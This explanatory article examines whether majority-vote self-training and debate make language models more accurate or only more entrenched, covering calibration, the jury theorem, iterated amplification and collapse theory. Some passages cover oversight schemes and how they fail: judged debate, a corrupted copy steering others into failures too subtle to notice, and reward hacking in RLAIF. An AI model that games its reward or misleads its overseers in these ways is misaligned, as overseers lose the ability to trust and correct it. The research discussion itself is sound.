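# Do Repeated Self-Training and Debate Make an AI Model's Beliefs More Accurate or Only More Extreme?

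## What it means to amplify a model's beliefs

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting a very large body of human writing. Developers then improve it with further training, much of which needs checked answers, such as a solved maths problem, code that passes its tests, or a person's rating of two replies. Self-training and debate are two families of methods meant to work without checked answers. In self-training, the model learns from outputs, labels or rewards that it produced itself. In debate, copies of a model argue over a question, and the outcome serves as the answer or as a signal for more training. Both feed a model's existing leanings back into it. The question is whether this makes those leanings more accurate or only stronger.

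Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Across many fresh conversations, the chatbot answers "throw it out" 60% of the time and "it's fine" 40% of the time. A developer treats the more common answer as correct and trains the model to give it. The chatbot then answers "throw it out" nearly every time, which is good advice, although nobody looked anything up. If 60% of the original answers had been "it's fine", the same training would have produced a chatbot that says the rice is safe nearly every time. In both cases, the developer would see that the model had become more consistent.

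### Reading a belief off a model

Here, a model's "belief" means the probability it gives to an answer, and the word does not imply inner conviction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similarly loose way, for whatever a model's output expresses.

Researchers measure this number in several ways. They can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, as in the rice example. On multiple-choice questions, they can read the probability of each option letter directly from the model's output. They can also ask the model to state a percentage, or have a second model rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the first model's text favours a claim. The team of He and Shirado used GPT-4o as the rater, and the ratings of two people and three other models correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. Raters therefore mostly agree on how confident a text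 sounds, but their agreement doesn't show whether the text matches how often the model gives each answer when sampled repeatedly.

It matters which of these readings a study uses, because they do not always track the same quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three of them on five small models of the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with the other two, agreement among ten sampled answers and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The researchers then asked the same questions under a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass, so that answering has a positive expected score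 only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that stated percentages matched actual accuracy least well. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the option probabilities matched it best, followed by sample frequencies and then verbal hedges such as "probably".

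Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report evidence on the other side in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked two model families 100 trivia questions and checked how often each measure of confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Stated confidence did so about 95% of the time, compared with under 80% for agreement with three additional samples. But three extra samples give only a crude frequency, and the two models made only seventeen errors between them, so this is weak evidence for preferring stated confidence in general. The more useful finding is that every sample agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Averaging does not remove these shared errors, because they go in the same direction across samples.

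Different readings of a model's confidence can move in opposite directions within one conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four of them while a user sent repeated follow-up messages to a Qwen2.5 model. Stated confidence fell, even where accuracy was flat or rising. On the same turns, the probability the model gave to its own wording often rose, and so did the reading of an internal classifier, including on answers that stayed wrong. The probability the model gave to "true" when grading its own answer barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. A claim that a procedure "made the model more confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reading it is based on. For self-training by majority vote, sample frequency is the natural choice because the training acts on it.

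### Sample, label, train, repeat

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, presents the simplest version of the self-training loop. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs receive scores, called rewards, and training shifts the model toward outputs that score well.

1. The model answers one question many times (64 times in their main experiments).
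2. A small program extracts the final answers and picks the most frequent. This becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
3. Each sampled answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, every other answer 0. This is the majority-vote reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded answers become more likely.
5. The adjusted model answers again, and its votes supply the next labels.

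The list does not include the correct answer, or ground truth. Other versions drop the vote and reward the model for confidence, for instance by giving higher rewards to outputs it rated as highly probable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, group the votes and certainty scores as intrinsic rewards, and argue mathematically that all of them drive a model toward sharpening, a shift of probability onto the answers it already favoured. The loop can also run without rewards. The model answers a pool of questions, the developer trains it to reproduce those answers, and the process repeats.

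### Two different things called debate

In the second loop, models argue, and the result becomes an answer or a training signal. "Debate" here can mean either of two procedures, and people often cite results for one as if they applied to the other.

The first is multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to get better answers out of an existing model. Several copies of the model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and writes a new one, and this repeats for a few rounds. No copy is assigned a side to defend. One example asks how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and the other 595. After seeing the second solution, the first copy corrected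 its count of rubies but still got the emeralds wrong, arriving at 560. One round later it settled on 595, which is right. Du and colleagues also noted that the final answers could become new training data, in which case the model would be trained on the results of its own debates.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines debate formally and adds the usual last step, a majority vote over the final answers. Under this definition, a plain majority vote is a debate with zero rounds, so the benefit of discussion is the gain over a vote taken at the start. In the paper's mathematical model, discussion on average leaves each copy's belief in the right answer unchanged.

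The second procedure is judged debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for a human to judge unaided. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training pushes each debater to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument to a point where the facts are easy to check, without having to survey every destination. The method depends on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

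Debaters need not be assigned sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play two roles, writing a solution to a maths problem and then criticising it. A weaker model, which the training left unchanged, judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes went to the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25.

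In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge to choose between a true and a false statement and to give a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after a debate. Debate moves beliefs toward the truth in this setting if more judges pick the true statement the second time. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They needed this comparison to tell whether judges had gained from hearing two sides or just from hearing a capable model talk.

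Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explicitly distinguish judged debate from round-robin discussion with a majority vote. For the present question, the important difference is whose beliefs change. Copies of a model revise their own beliefs in multi-agent debate such as round-robin discussion, whereas in judged debate the judge revises its beliefs and the debaters change only if someone trains them on the verdicts. So if copies of a model talk one another into a wrong answer, that is weak evidence about how a judge would do after hearing a debater committed to the opposing side. A judge's improvement is equally weak evidence that discussion would improve the debaters.

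### Accuracy, confidence, calibration, entrenchment

A loop of either kind can change four things, and they do not have to change together.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Confidence is how much probability the model puts on the answer it gives. A model is calibrated when the two match, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers, mostly through prompting and without any change to their weights. It found that overconfidence grew over the rounds, including in a model whose accuracy was improving.

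Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separate confidence from accuracy more cleanly in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had a small Qwen3 model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and did this five times. Accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. From a calibrated start, confidence rose to about five percentage points above accuracy. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, and an ordinary accuracy benchmark would have shown almost none of these changes.

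A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found that stated confidence, after rescaling, stayed close to that average. It scored well on calibration, as would a forecaster who gave the average chance of rain every morning, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Staying near the average is less effective for getting a good Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the probability given to an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Agreement among samples had a worse calibration error than stated confidence but a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

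He, Shirado and their co-authors define entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update toward the view one already favors, regardless of evidence. A rational reasoner has no such tendency, because someone who expects, before seeing any new evidence, to be surer tomorrow already has reason to be surer today. A rational reasoner's expected next belief therefore equals the present one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the Martingale Score in the paper's title measures how far a model's beliefs depart from that property.

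### A worked example

Suppose a model is given a large set of questions with two possible answers each. It assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%, where it leans toward the wrong answer. If each question is asked once, the model answers correctly 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time.

In the majority-vote loop, when there are two possible answers and enough samples, the majority is right if a single sample is right more than half the time, and wrong if it is right less than half the time (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). At 60 to 40, a vote among 11 samples picks the favoured answer about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98%. If the loop ends when the model puts 100% on its favoured answer to every question, a single sample is then right 70% of the time.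 But the Brier score rises from 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22 to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by answering "fifty-fifty" to everything.

The steps in between are worth a look:

| Probability on the favoured answer | Single samples that are right | Confidence minus accuracy of the favoured answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (start) | 54% | −10 points | 0.22 |
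| 0.7 | 58% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 62% | +10 points | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 66% | +20 points | 0.25 |
| 1.0 (end) | 70% | +30 points | 0.30 |

The model started out underconfident. It gave its favoured answer a probability of only 0.6, but that answer was right 70% of the time. A little sharpening therefore improved its beliefs on every measure. As sharpening pushed the probability past 0.7, individual samples kept getting more accurate, but the probabilities got worse. Whether these more extreme beliefs are an improvement depends on whether the user needs answers or probabilities. A user who already took the majority answer from many samples gained nothing, because the favoured answer was right on 70% of questions in every row.

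Every belief in the example moved in the direction it already leaned, without any new evidence, so the example is also a pure case of entrenchment. The loop raised accuracy because the model already leaned the right way on 70% of the questions. If it had leaned the right way on only 30%, the same loop would have lowered single-sample accuracy from 46% to 30% and worsened the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.70.

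### Why the difference matters

A developer with an answer key could count the questions on which the model leans the wrong way, or stop training when accuracy peaks. But as Kenton and colleagues remark, anyone who had such labels would train on them directly. Developers want these methods for work where labels are missing, such as summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and disputes about values, all of which Kenton's team list. He, Zuo and their co-authors expect the shortage to get worse as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields, because fewer people will be able to identify the right answer. On such questions, a developer can see the samples agree more and more but can't tell from this whether the model is in the 70% or the 30%. Researchers therefore mostly study the loops on maths problems and trivia, where they can withhold the answer key during training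 and use it afterwards to check the results.

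## Theory of voting and self-training

Some effects of these loops follow from probability alone, whatever the model. The oldest relevant result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors are all equally likely to be right and that they err independently. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each juror's probability of being right is above one half, and zero if it is below. The same rule applies to two-answer votes among a model's samples.

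### How much a vote helps

If three voters each err independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or when all three do, which has probability ε³. The total is 3ε² − 2ε³. Voting therefore lowers an error rate of 0.1 to 0.028 but raises an error rate of 0.6 to 0.648. A second vote, among three such majorities, lowers the first rate further to 0.002 and raises the second to 0.716.

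A model's average error rate does not reliably predict which of these will happen. Suppose a model errs 10% of the time on average, but 60% of the time on a tenth of the questions and about 4.4% of the time on the rest. The three-way vote nearly eliminates errors on the easy questions but adds some on the hard ones. The overall error rate falls to 7.0%, compared with the 2.8% that the formula gives for a model that errs equally often on every question. More voters would not help much, because the error rate on the hard tenth would approach 100%.

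Samples from one fixed model are independent once the question is fixed, so their shared errors come from some questions being harder for the model than others. Different models can share errors for other reasons, such as learning from the same misleading web pages. Suppose three voters, each with an error rate of 10%, all copy one source with the same error rate 30% of the time and judge independently otherwise. Their majority is wrong 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.028 ≈ 5.0% of the time. With an unlimited number of such voters, the majority would still be wrong 3% of the time.

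Paul Christiano, who helped propose judged debate, suggested a version of this vote for AI agents whose tasks have no single right answer. The aim, which he calls reliability amplification, is to make an agent that usually behaves well do so more dependably. Three copies of the agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves or rejects the proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

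Suppose each of the three copies has a small chance ε of going bad. Two bad copies are rare, so the failure rate depends almost entirely on the case with one bad copy, which has a probability of about 3ε. Choosing among the three proposals at random would then pick the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The vote helps only if the good copies recognise good proposals better than chance. Jurors on a factual question meet this condition automatically, because those who are right all give the same answer. But suppose a task has 99 good solutions and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. If the good copies can't agree, there may be no way to tell the bad solution from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Christiano also had to assume that the copies are about equally capable, since a bad agent much cleverer than the others could steer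 them into failures too subtle for them to notice.

### Iterated amplification

A plain vote among copies of a model can only select an answer that at least one copy already gives. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification as a way to train a model on better answers than it can produce alone.

A person receives a question too large to answer directly, such as what the main risks are in a hundred-page engineering design. The person breaks it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the replies. Researchers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, a step called distillation. The improved model answers the next round of smaller questions, and the cycle repeats. At first the model's replies are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need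 no help. The model learns those simple answers, and the person can then use it to answer slightly harder questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies.

Like majority-vote training, this loop uses no answer key, but each of its training targets comes from more work than the model can do in a single step.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five computational puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and finding where an item ends up after as many as 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. The model learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. But those examples came from a hand-written program rather than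 a person. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can be stable when the guidance is right. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether people can break up messier questions at all.

Splitting a question also creates more chances to fail. If an answer depends on ten smaller answers, each wrong 1% of the time, and any error makes the whole answer wrong, it will be wrong 9.6% of the time. Christiano proposed alternating two kinds of amplification, combining copies and voting. Combining copies multiplies a small error rate by some constant, while a good vote roughly squares it, so the error rate falls overall if it starts low enough. With ten parts and one three-way vote per round, the break-even point is about 0.35%. A model that starts with an error rate of 0.1% gets to 0.03% after one round, while one that starts at 1% gets to 2.6%, then 13%, then 86%. These figures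 assume that errors are independent, which is the favourable case.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed exchange about the scheme. In it, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky raises objections and Christiano replies to each.

Yudkowsky argues that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not be well-intentioned itself. If many people each carry out one small piece of a computation that none of them understands, their good intentions don't affect what the computation does. Christiano replies that systems go wrong because an optimisation process inside them pushes toward a bad result. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them without introducing one, so it doesn't rely on the whole inheriting good intentions from its parts. He grants that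 the plan fails if this can't be done, and hopes to settle the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.

Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies to any loop in which a model learns from itself. If a Go-playing network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, a developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run that for another 200 steps, and repeat. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, improved through a similar cycle, but the rules of Go determined which games it had won. Without such an outside check, the network can only move toward the opinion it would have reached anyway, which may be a poor one. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers. So he and Yudkowsky disagree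 partly about where human reflection leads in the long run. Christiano's expectation plays the same role as the jury theorem's condition that each juror be right more than half the time.

They also discuss copying errors. Distillation imitates the person with their helpers imperfectly, and the next round imitates a system built from these imperfect imitations. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour survives this, since an imitation that people can't tell from the original could still contain any flaw they can't detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible, and relies instead on two tools that don't exist yet: a smarter overseer with insight into a weaker agent's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst.

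*Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a small project, funded by Christiano, to measure how overseer failures build up in iterated amplification. The researcher planned to compare supervised training with reinforcement learning, where a separate vote might be unnecessary. Christiano had argued that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only 0.01, too little to make a very bad action worth taking. The first runs used supervised training with a tiny model on easy tasks, and the trained model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. This is weak evidence, because mistakes in the set-up made some of the other results useless and the researcher later left the field.

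### What a majority-vote reward converges to

Majority-vote training uses the outcome of a vote to change the model itself, and He and colleagues derived the effect of repeating it over many rounds. They start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference version.

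For a fixed reward, the best possible model under this objective has a simple form. It takes each output's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), where e ≈ 2.718, and rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so if the most frequent answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

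Under the formula, each idealised update multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(1/β). These odds are the probability of that answer divided by the probability of everything else.

With β = 1 and a starting belief of 0.60, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.1, then 11.1, then 30.1, and the belief rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the favoured answer is wrong, belief in the right one falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

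The updates compound because each one takes the current model as its reference. If the penalty always measured the distance from the original model, and the same answer kept winning the vote, the belief would stop at 0.80. In practice, the choice of reference model matters only if the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, a single update multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which raises a belief from 0.60 to above 0.9999.

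He et al. prove that the belief converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to its optimum. The second assumption allows for real training, which takes only a small step each round. If every update reached its optimum, the gap between the belief and 1 would eventually shrink each round to e^(−1/β) of its previous size, or about 37% for β = 1.

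Much of the theorem's conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, since an answer that wins every vote and always gains probability must eventually take over. The theorem also shows how fast this happens and describes the end state. The model loses the solutions that lead to other answers but keeps the original relative probabilities among those that lead to the favoured answer, so it can still reach that answer in many different ways.

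The researchers checked the assumptions by training on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose at each of the first ten steps. On one problem, its share rose from 6.6% at the first step to 99% at the fiftieth. Training can therefore amplify an answer that starts well short of a majority, because the answer only has to be more common than each of its rivals.

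He and colleagues ordinarily use eight samples and consider the resulting majority reasonably stable, but that assumption is safer with 1,024. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins a vote of eight samples 29% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. A few such results early in training could lead the model to settle on the answer it initially gave less often, which could correct an error or create one.

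For the other rewards that a model can assign to itself, He and colleagues offer a proof sketch. If more probable outputs always earn higher rewards, each update widens the gap between the favoured output and its rivals. Self-certainty, which rewards next-word predictions that are far from a uniform guess, needs a separate analysis because the sketch doesn't cover it. The claim that all intrinsic rewards lead to sharpening is therefore proved only for majority voting, and only under the assumptions above.

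### Training on unselected samples

A developer could also skip the vote and train on every sample. The theory of iterated learning, which comes from research on the evolution of language, applies to repeated training of this kind. In iterated learning, each learner hears some sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces the sentences that the next learner hears.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates those probabilities using the evidence. Where the chain ends up depends on how the learners use the updated probabilities.

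In a chain of learners, each learner hears two sentences from the previous speaker and then adopts dialect A or B. Every learner's prior gives A a 60% chance, and each sentence fits the speaker's dialect 80% of the time. If learners pick a dialect at random, in proportion to their updated probabilities, then in the long run they speak A 60% of the time, the same as in the prior. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a speaker uses A rises from zero to 58% in five generations.

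Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any set of languages and any amount of data per learner, as long as the chain can't get permanently stuck in one language. More data makes transmission more faithful, so the drift takes longer but ends in the same place. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this theory to language models that train on their own text. In its experiment, each generation receives 50,000 passages, much more data than in typical studies with people. According to the paper, this should slow the amplification of bias but not eliminate it.

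For a language model, the prior consists of the tendencies it brings to the training data. The chain gradually loses anything the first generation learned from real evidence beyond those tendencies. The majority-vote loop pushes a 60% belief to 100%, whereas in the sampling chain a 60% prior produces a 60% belief, and no belief becomes more extreme than it was in the prior.

The chain behaves differently if each learner adopts whichever dialect is more probable. A learner who hears one sentence of each kind has no evidence either way, so follows the prior and adopts A. The chain switches from A to B only if both of an A speaker's sentences fit B, which has a probability of 0.2² = 0.04. The probability of switching from B to A is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because the chain stays at B only if both sentences fit B. In the long run, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90% of learners speak A. The share would also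 be 90% if the prior for A were 51%.

This exaggeration depends on how many sentences each learner hears. If each hears only one, that sentence always outweighs the 60% prior, and the chain spends half its time in each dialect. Griffiths and Kalish find that both the prior and the data determine the result when learners pick the most probable hypothesis.

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this second kind of chain to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They argue that if every generation passes on data from its most probable hypothesis, belief eventually concentrates on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This is an idealisation. In the example with two dialects, the chain moves in the same direction but stays at 90% because unlucky sentences keep switching it back.

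Concentration can be useful. If a good hypothesis is only slightly more probable than a bad one, a model that samples from both gives bad answers almost half the time. Ren and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid this by always taking the most probable output, but then the outputs would have no variety. After several rounds of iterated learning, the model samples freely from the good hypothesis alone. However, the process also discards a second good hypothesis that was only slightly less probable than the first. Ren and colleagues give this as a reason why repeated self-training can make a model less creative.

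Their theory includes a step that can change which beliefs the process ends with. After learning from data and before passing data on, each generation attempts a task, which rules out the hypotheses that fail at it. Belief then concentrates on a peak of the prior among the remaining hypotheses. If the task involves outside information, such as running a program to see whether it works, this step can move beliefs toward the truth. A majority vote is also a filter, but what passes depends on the model's own beliefs rather than on outside information.

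How far these results apply to real models depends on whether the models learn roughly as Bayesians do. Ren and colleagues argue that a model's responses to examples in its prompt approximate Bayesian updating, under assumptions they admit don't hold exactly for every system. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same correspondence to measure a model's prior assumptions by running a chain until it settles. The paper also warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. In chains of real models, rare events can disappear from the data, which the sampling theorem does not predict.

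### Many questions in one network

The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters to answer all of them, so training on one question also changes its answers to others. This could explain why the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues stayed stable with 128 or fewer training questions and failed with 512 or more. If each question sharpened independently, the number of questions would not matter.

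Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a simple model of the coupling. There are N questions with two possible answers, say yes and no. The model's belief in "yes" on question i is a logit zᵢ, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 0.5 means 62%. Each logit has two parts:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ is specific to question i, while v is common to all questions. v represents anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a general preference for "yes", and λ sets how strongly the questions depend on it.

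With three samples per vote, training pushes a question's logit by an average of F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the current belief in "yes". The push is zero at 50%. On either side of 50%, it moves the belief further away, but it shrinks as the belief approaches 0% or 100%. It is strongest at beliefs of 21% and 79%, which are also the limits of the unstable range.

To see why, suppose half the questions have a logit of +0.5 and half have a logit of −0.5, so that their pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the questions that lean toward "yes" move to 0.6, where the push is 0.067, and the others move to −0.4, where it is −0.047. The net push is now positive, so v rises further and raises every logit again. A bias shared by all the questions therefore grows when the model is undecided on them. If the questions instead start at +2 and −2 (beliefs of 88% and 12%), the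 same increase produces pushes of 0.076 and −0.084. The net push is then negative and brings v back down, so the shared bias shrinks when the model is more decided.

Sharpening eventually carries every question out of the unstable range, so the outcome is a race. Each question's own parameter moves only when that question comes up, which happens less often the more questions there are. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. A larger training set therefore keeps the questions undecided for longer, while the common bias grows as fast as before. If the bias starts at size δ, it becomes large enough to flip answers at about

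N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G), with G = ln(F at the edge of the range / F at the start).

For questions that start at a logit of ±0.5, F is 0.058 at the start and 0.096 at the edge, which gives G = 0.514. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the critical number is 4.6 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 900 questions. With more questions than that, all of them end up with the same answer. The majority-vote reward goes to 1 because the samples always agree, and accuracy drops to the share of questions for which that answer is correct.

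Ding simulated this model with real sampling, votes and batches, starting with the majority answer correct on 80% of questions. At λ = 0.1 and a starting logit of 0.5, the transition came at about 536 questions, earlier than the formula's 900, for two reasons. The formula leaves out a constant, and solving the noise-free equations exactly for δ = 0.01 gives about 700. The random noise in training also acted like a starting bias of about 0.02 instead of 0.01. In runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

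The critical number responded to each setting in the direction that the theory predicts:

| Setting varied in Ding's simulations | Range of the setting | Critical number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the shared parameter (λ) | 0.28 to 0.035 | 60 to 5,750 |
| Initial logit | 0.15 to 1.1 (54% to 75%) | 189 to 8,740 |
| Questions per training batch | 8 to 128 | 355 to 765 |
| Samples per vote | 3 to 16 | 548 to 1,557 |

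Models that started outside the unstable range never collapsed. With initial beliefs of 80% or more, the answer didn't change on any question, even when Ding trained some of these models ten times as long. But a model that started out undecided on 30% of the questions and confident on the rest still collapsed, at about 14,700 questions.

Ding then tested a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a task with known answers. The network sees six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Ding trained it first with labels, then with majority-vote rewards only. Ding compared an ordinary network with a version that also ran on the input with its two halves swapped and subtracted the second result from the first, which cancelled any push toward the same answer on every input.

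None of the 168 runs of the version with the subtraction collapsed. When Ding added back a shared parameter at sufficient strength, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes this kind of failure, because the experiment removed it and then restored it in the same network. The ordinary network collapsed more often with more training questions. In one condition, collapses rose from zero of six runs with 16 questions to all six with 512 or more.

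The theory did much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured the shared and separate effects in each network before the majority-vote training and used them in the simulation to predict the outcome. The predictions were correct in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. The simulation ranked the risk of collapse fairly well, mostly by identifying the networks without a shared direction, but it predicted that 46% of runs would collapse and 71% did. One ordinary network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth of a common bias, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

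Part of the reason is that the networks changed as they learned. Sharpening a network's answers to one question tends to reinforce the answers it already prefers on other questions, which protects against collapse. In some networks, training quickly weakened this tendency. But the ordinary networks changed much less, so this does not explain their failures.

To prevent collapse, Ding added a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across each batch of questions. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it stopped the network from giving every question the same answer in all 24 runs, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. A network has many shared directions, and when the bonus blocked the most obvious one, another became dominant. The network grew confident in an arbitrary rule that kept the answers balanced but had nothing to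 do with the sums. Checking only for repeated answers would not have revealed this failure. Ding did not test any pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether the same mechanism caused the failures with 512 or more questions that prompted the theory.

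## Theory of debate

Unlike self-training, multi-agent debate does not change a model's parameters, so copies of the model influence one another only through the text they read. Choi and colleagues represent this influence mathematically as each copy counting the answers it reads, and their model predicts that discussion brings no benefit on average.

### Discussion as counting

Each agent in their model holds a number of counts for every possible answer. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one believes in the right answer with a probability of 3/5, or 0.6. A round of debate has three steps:

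1. Each agent picks an answer at random, in proportion to its counts.
2. Each agent reads everyone's answers, including its own.
3. Each agent adds one count for every answer it has read.

The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The third step is the standard Bayesian update for this distribution.

Suppose five agents all start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. If k of their five answers are right, each agent adds k to its count for the right answer and 5 to its total, so its belief in the right answer becomes (3 + k)/10. On average, three of the five answers are right, which gives 6/10, the same belief as before. The general proof uses the same reasoning. On average, the right answer has the same share of the new counts as of the old ones, so adding them leaves its expected share unchanged,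 and the belief is therefore a martingale.

In a single debate, the belief can still end far from where it began. After one round, it is 0.3 if all five answers were wrong and 0.8 if all five were right. It falls below 0.5 in about 9% of debates and lands on 0.5 in another 23%. The next round starts from the new belief, but the steps get smaller because five new counts shift the belief less when the agent already holds 10 or 15. If debates went on indefinitely, the belief would settle at a different value in each one, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. Choi and colleagues relate the process to the Pólya urn, a classic model in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Majority-vote training, by contrast, can push a belief of 0.6 all the way to 1.

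The scatter makes a final vote slightly less accurate. The majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time if they vote immediately, but 66.7% of the time if they vote after one round, because all five then share whatever belief the round produced. On a question where the agents start at 0.4, discussion raises the majority's accuracy by the same amount, from 31.7% to 33.3%. The model thus fits the benchmark tests of Choi and colleagues, in which voting accounted for most of the gains from multi-agent debate.

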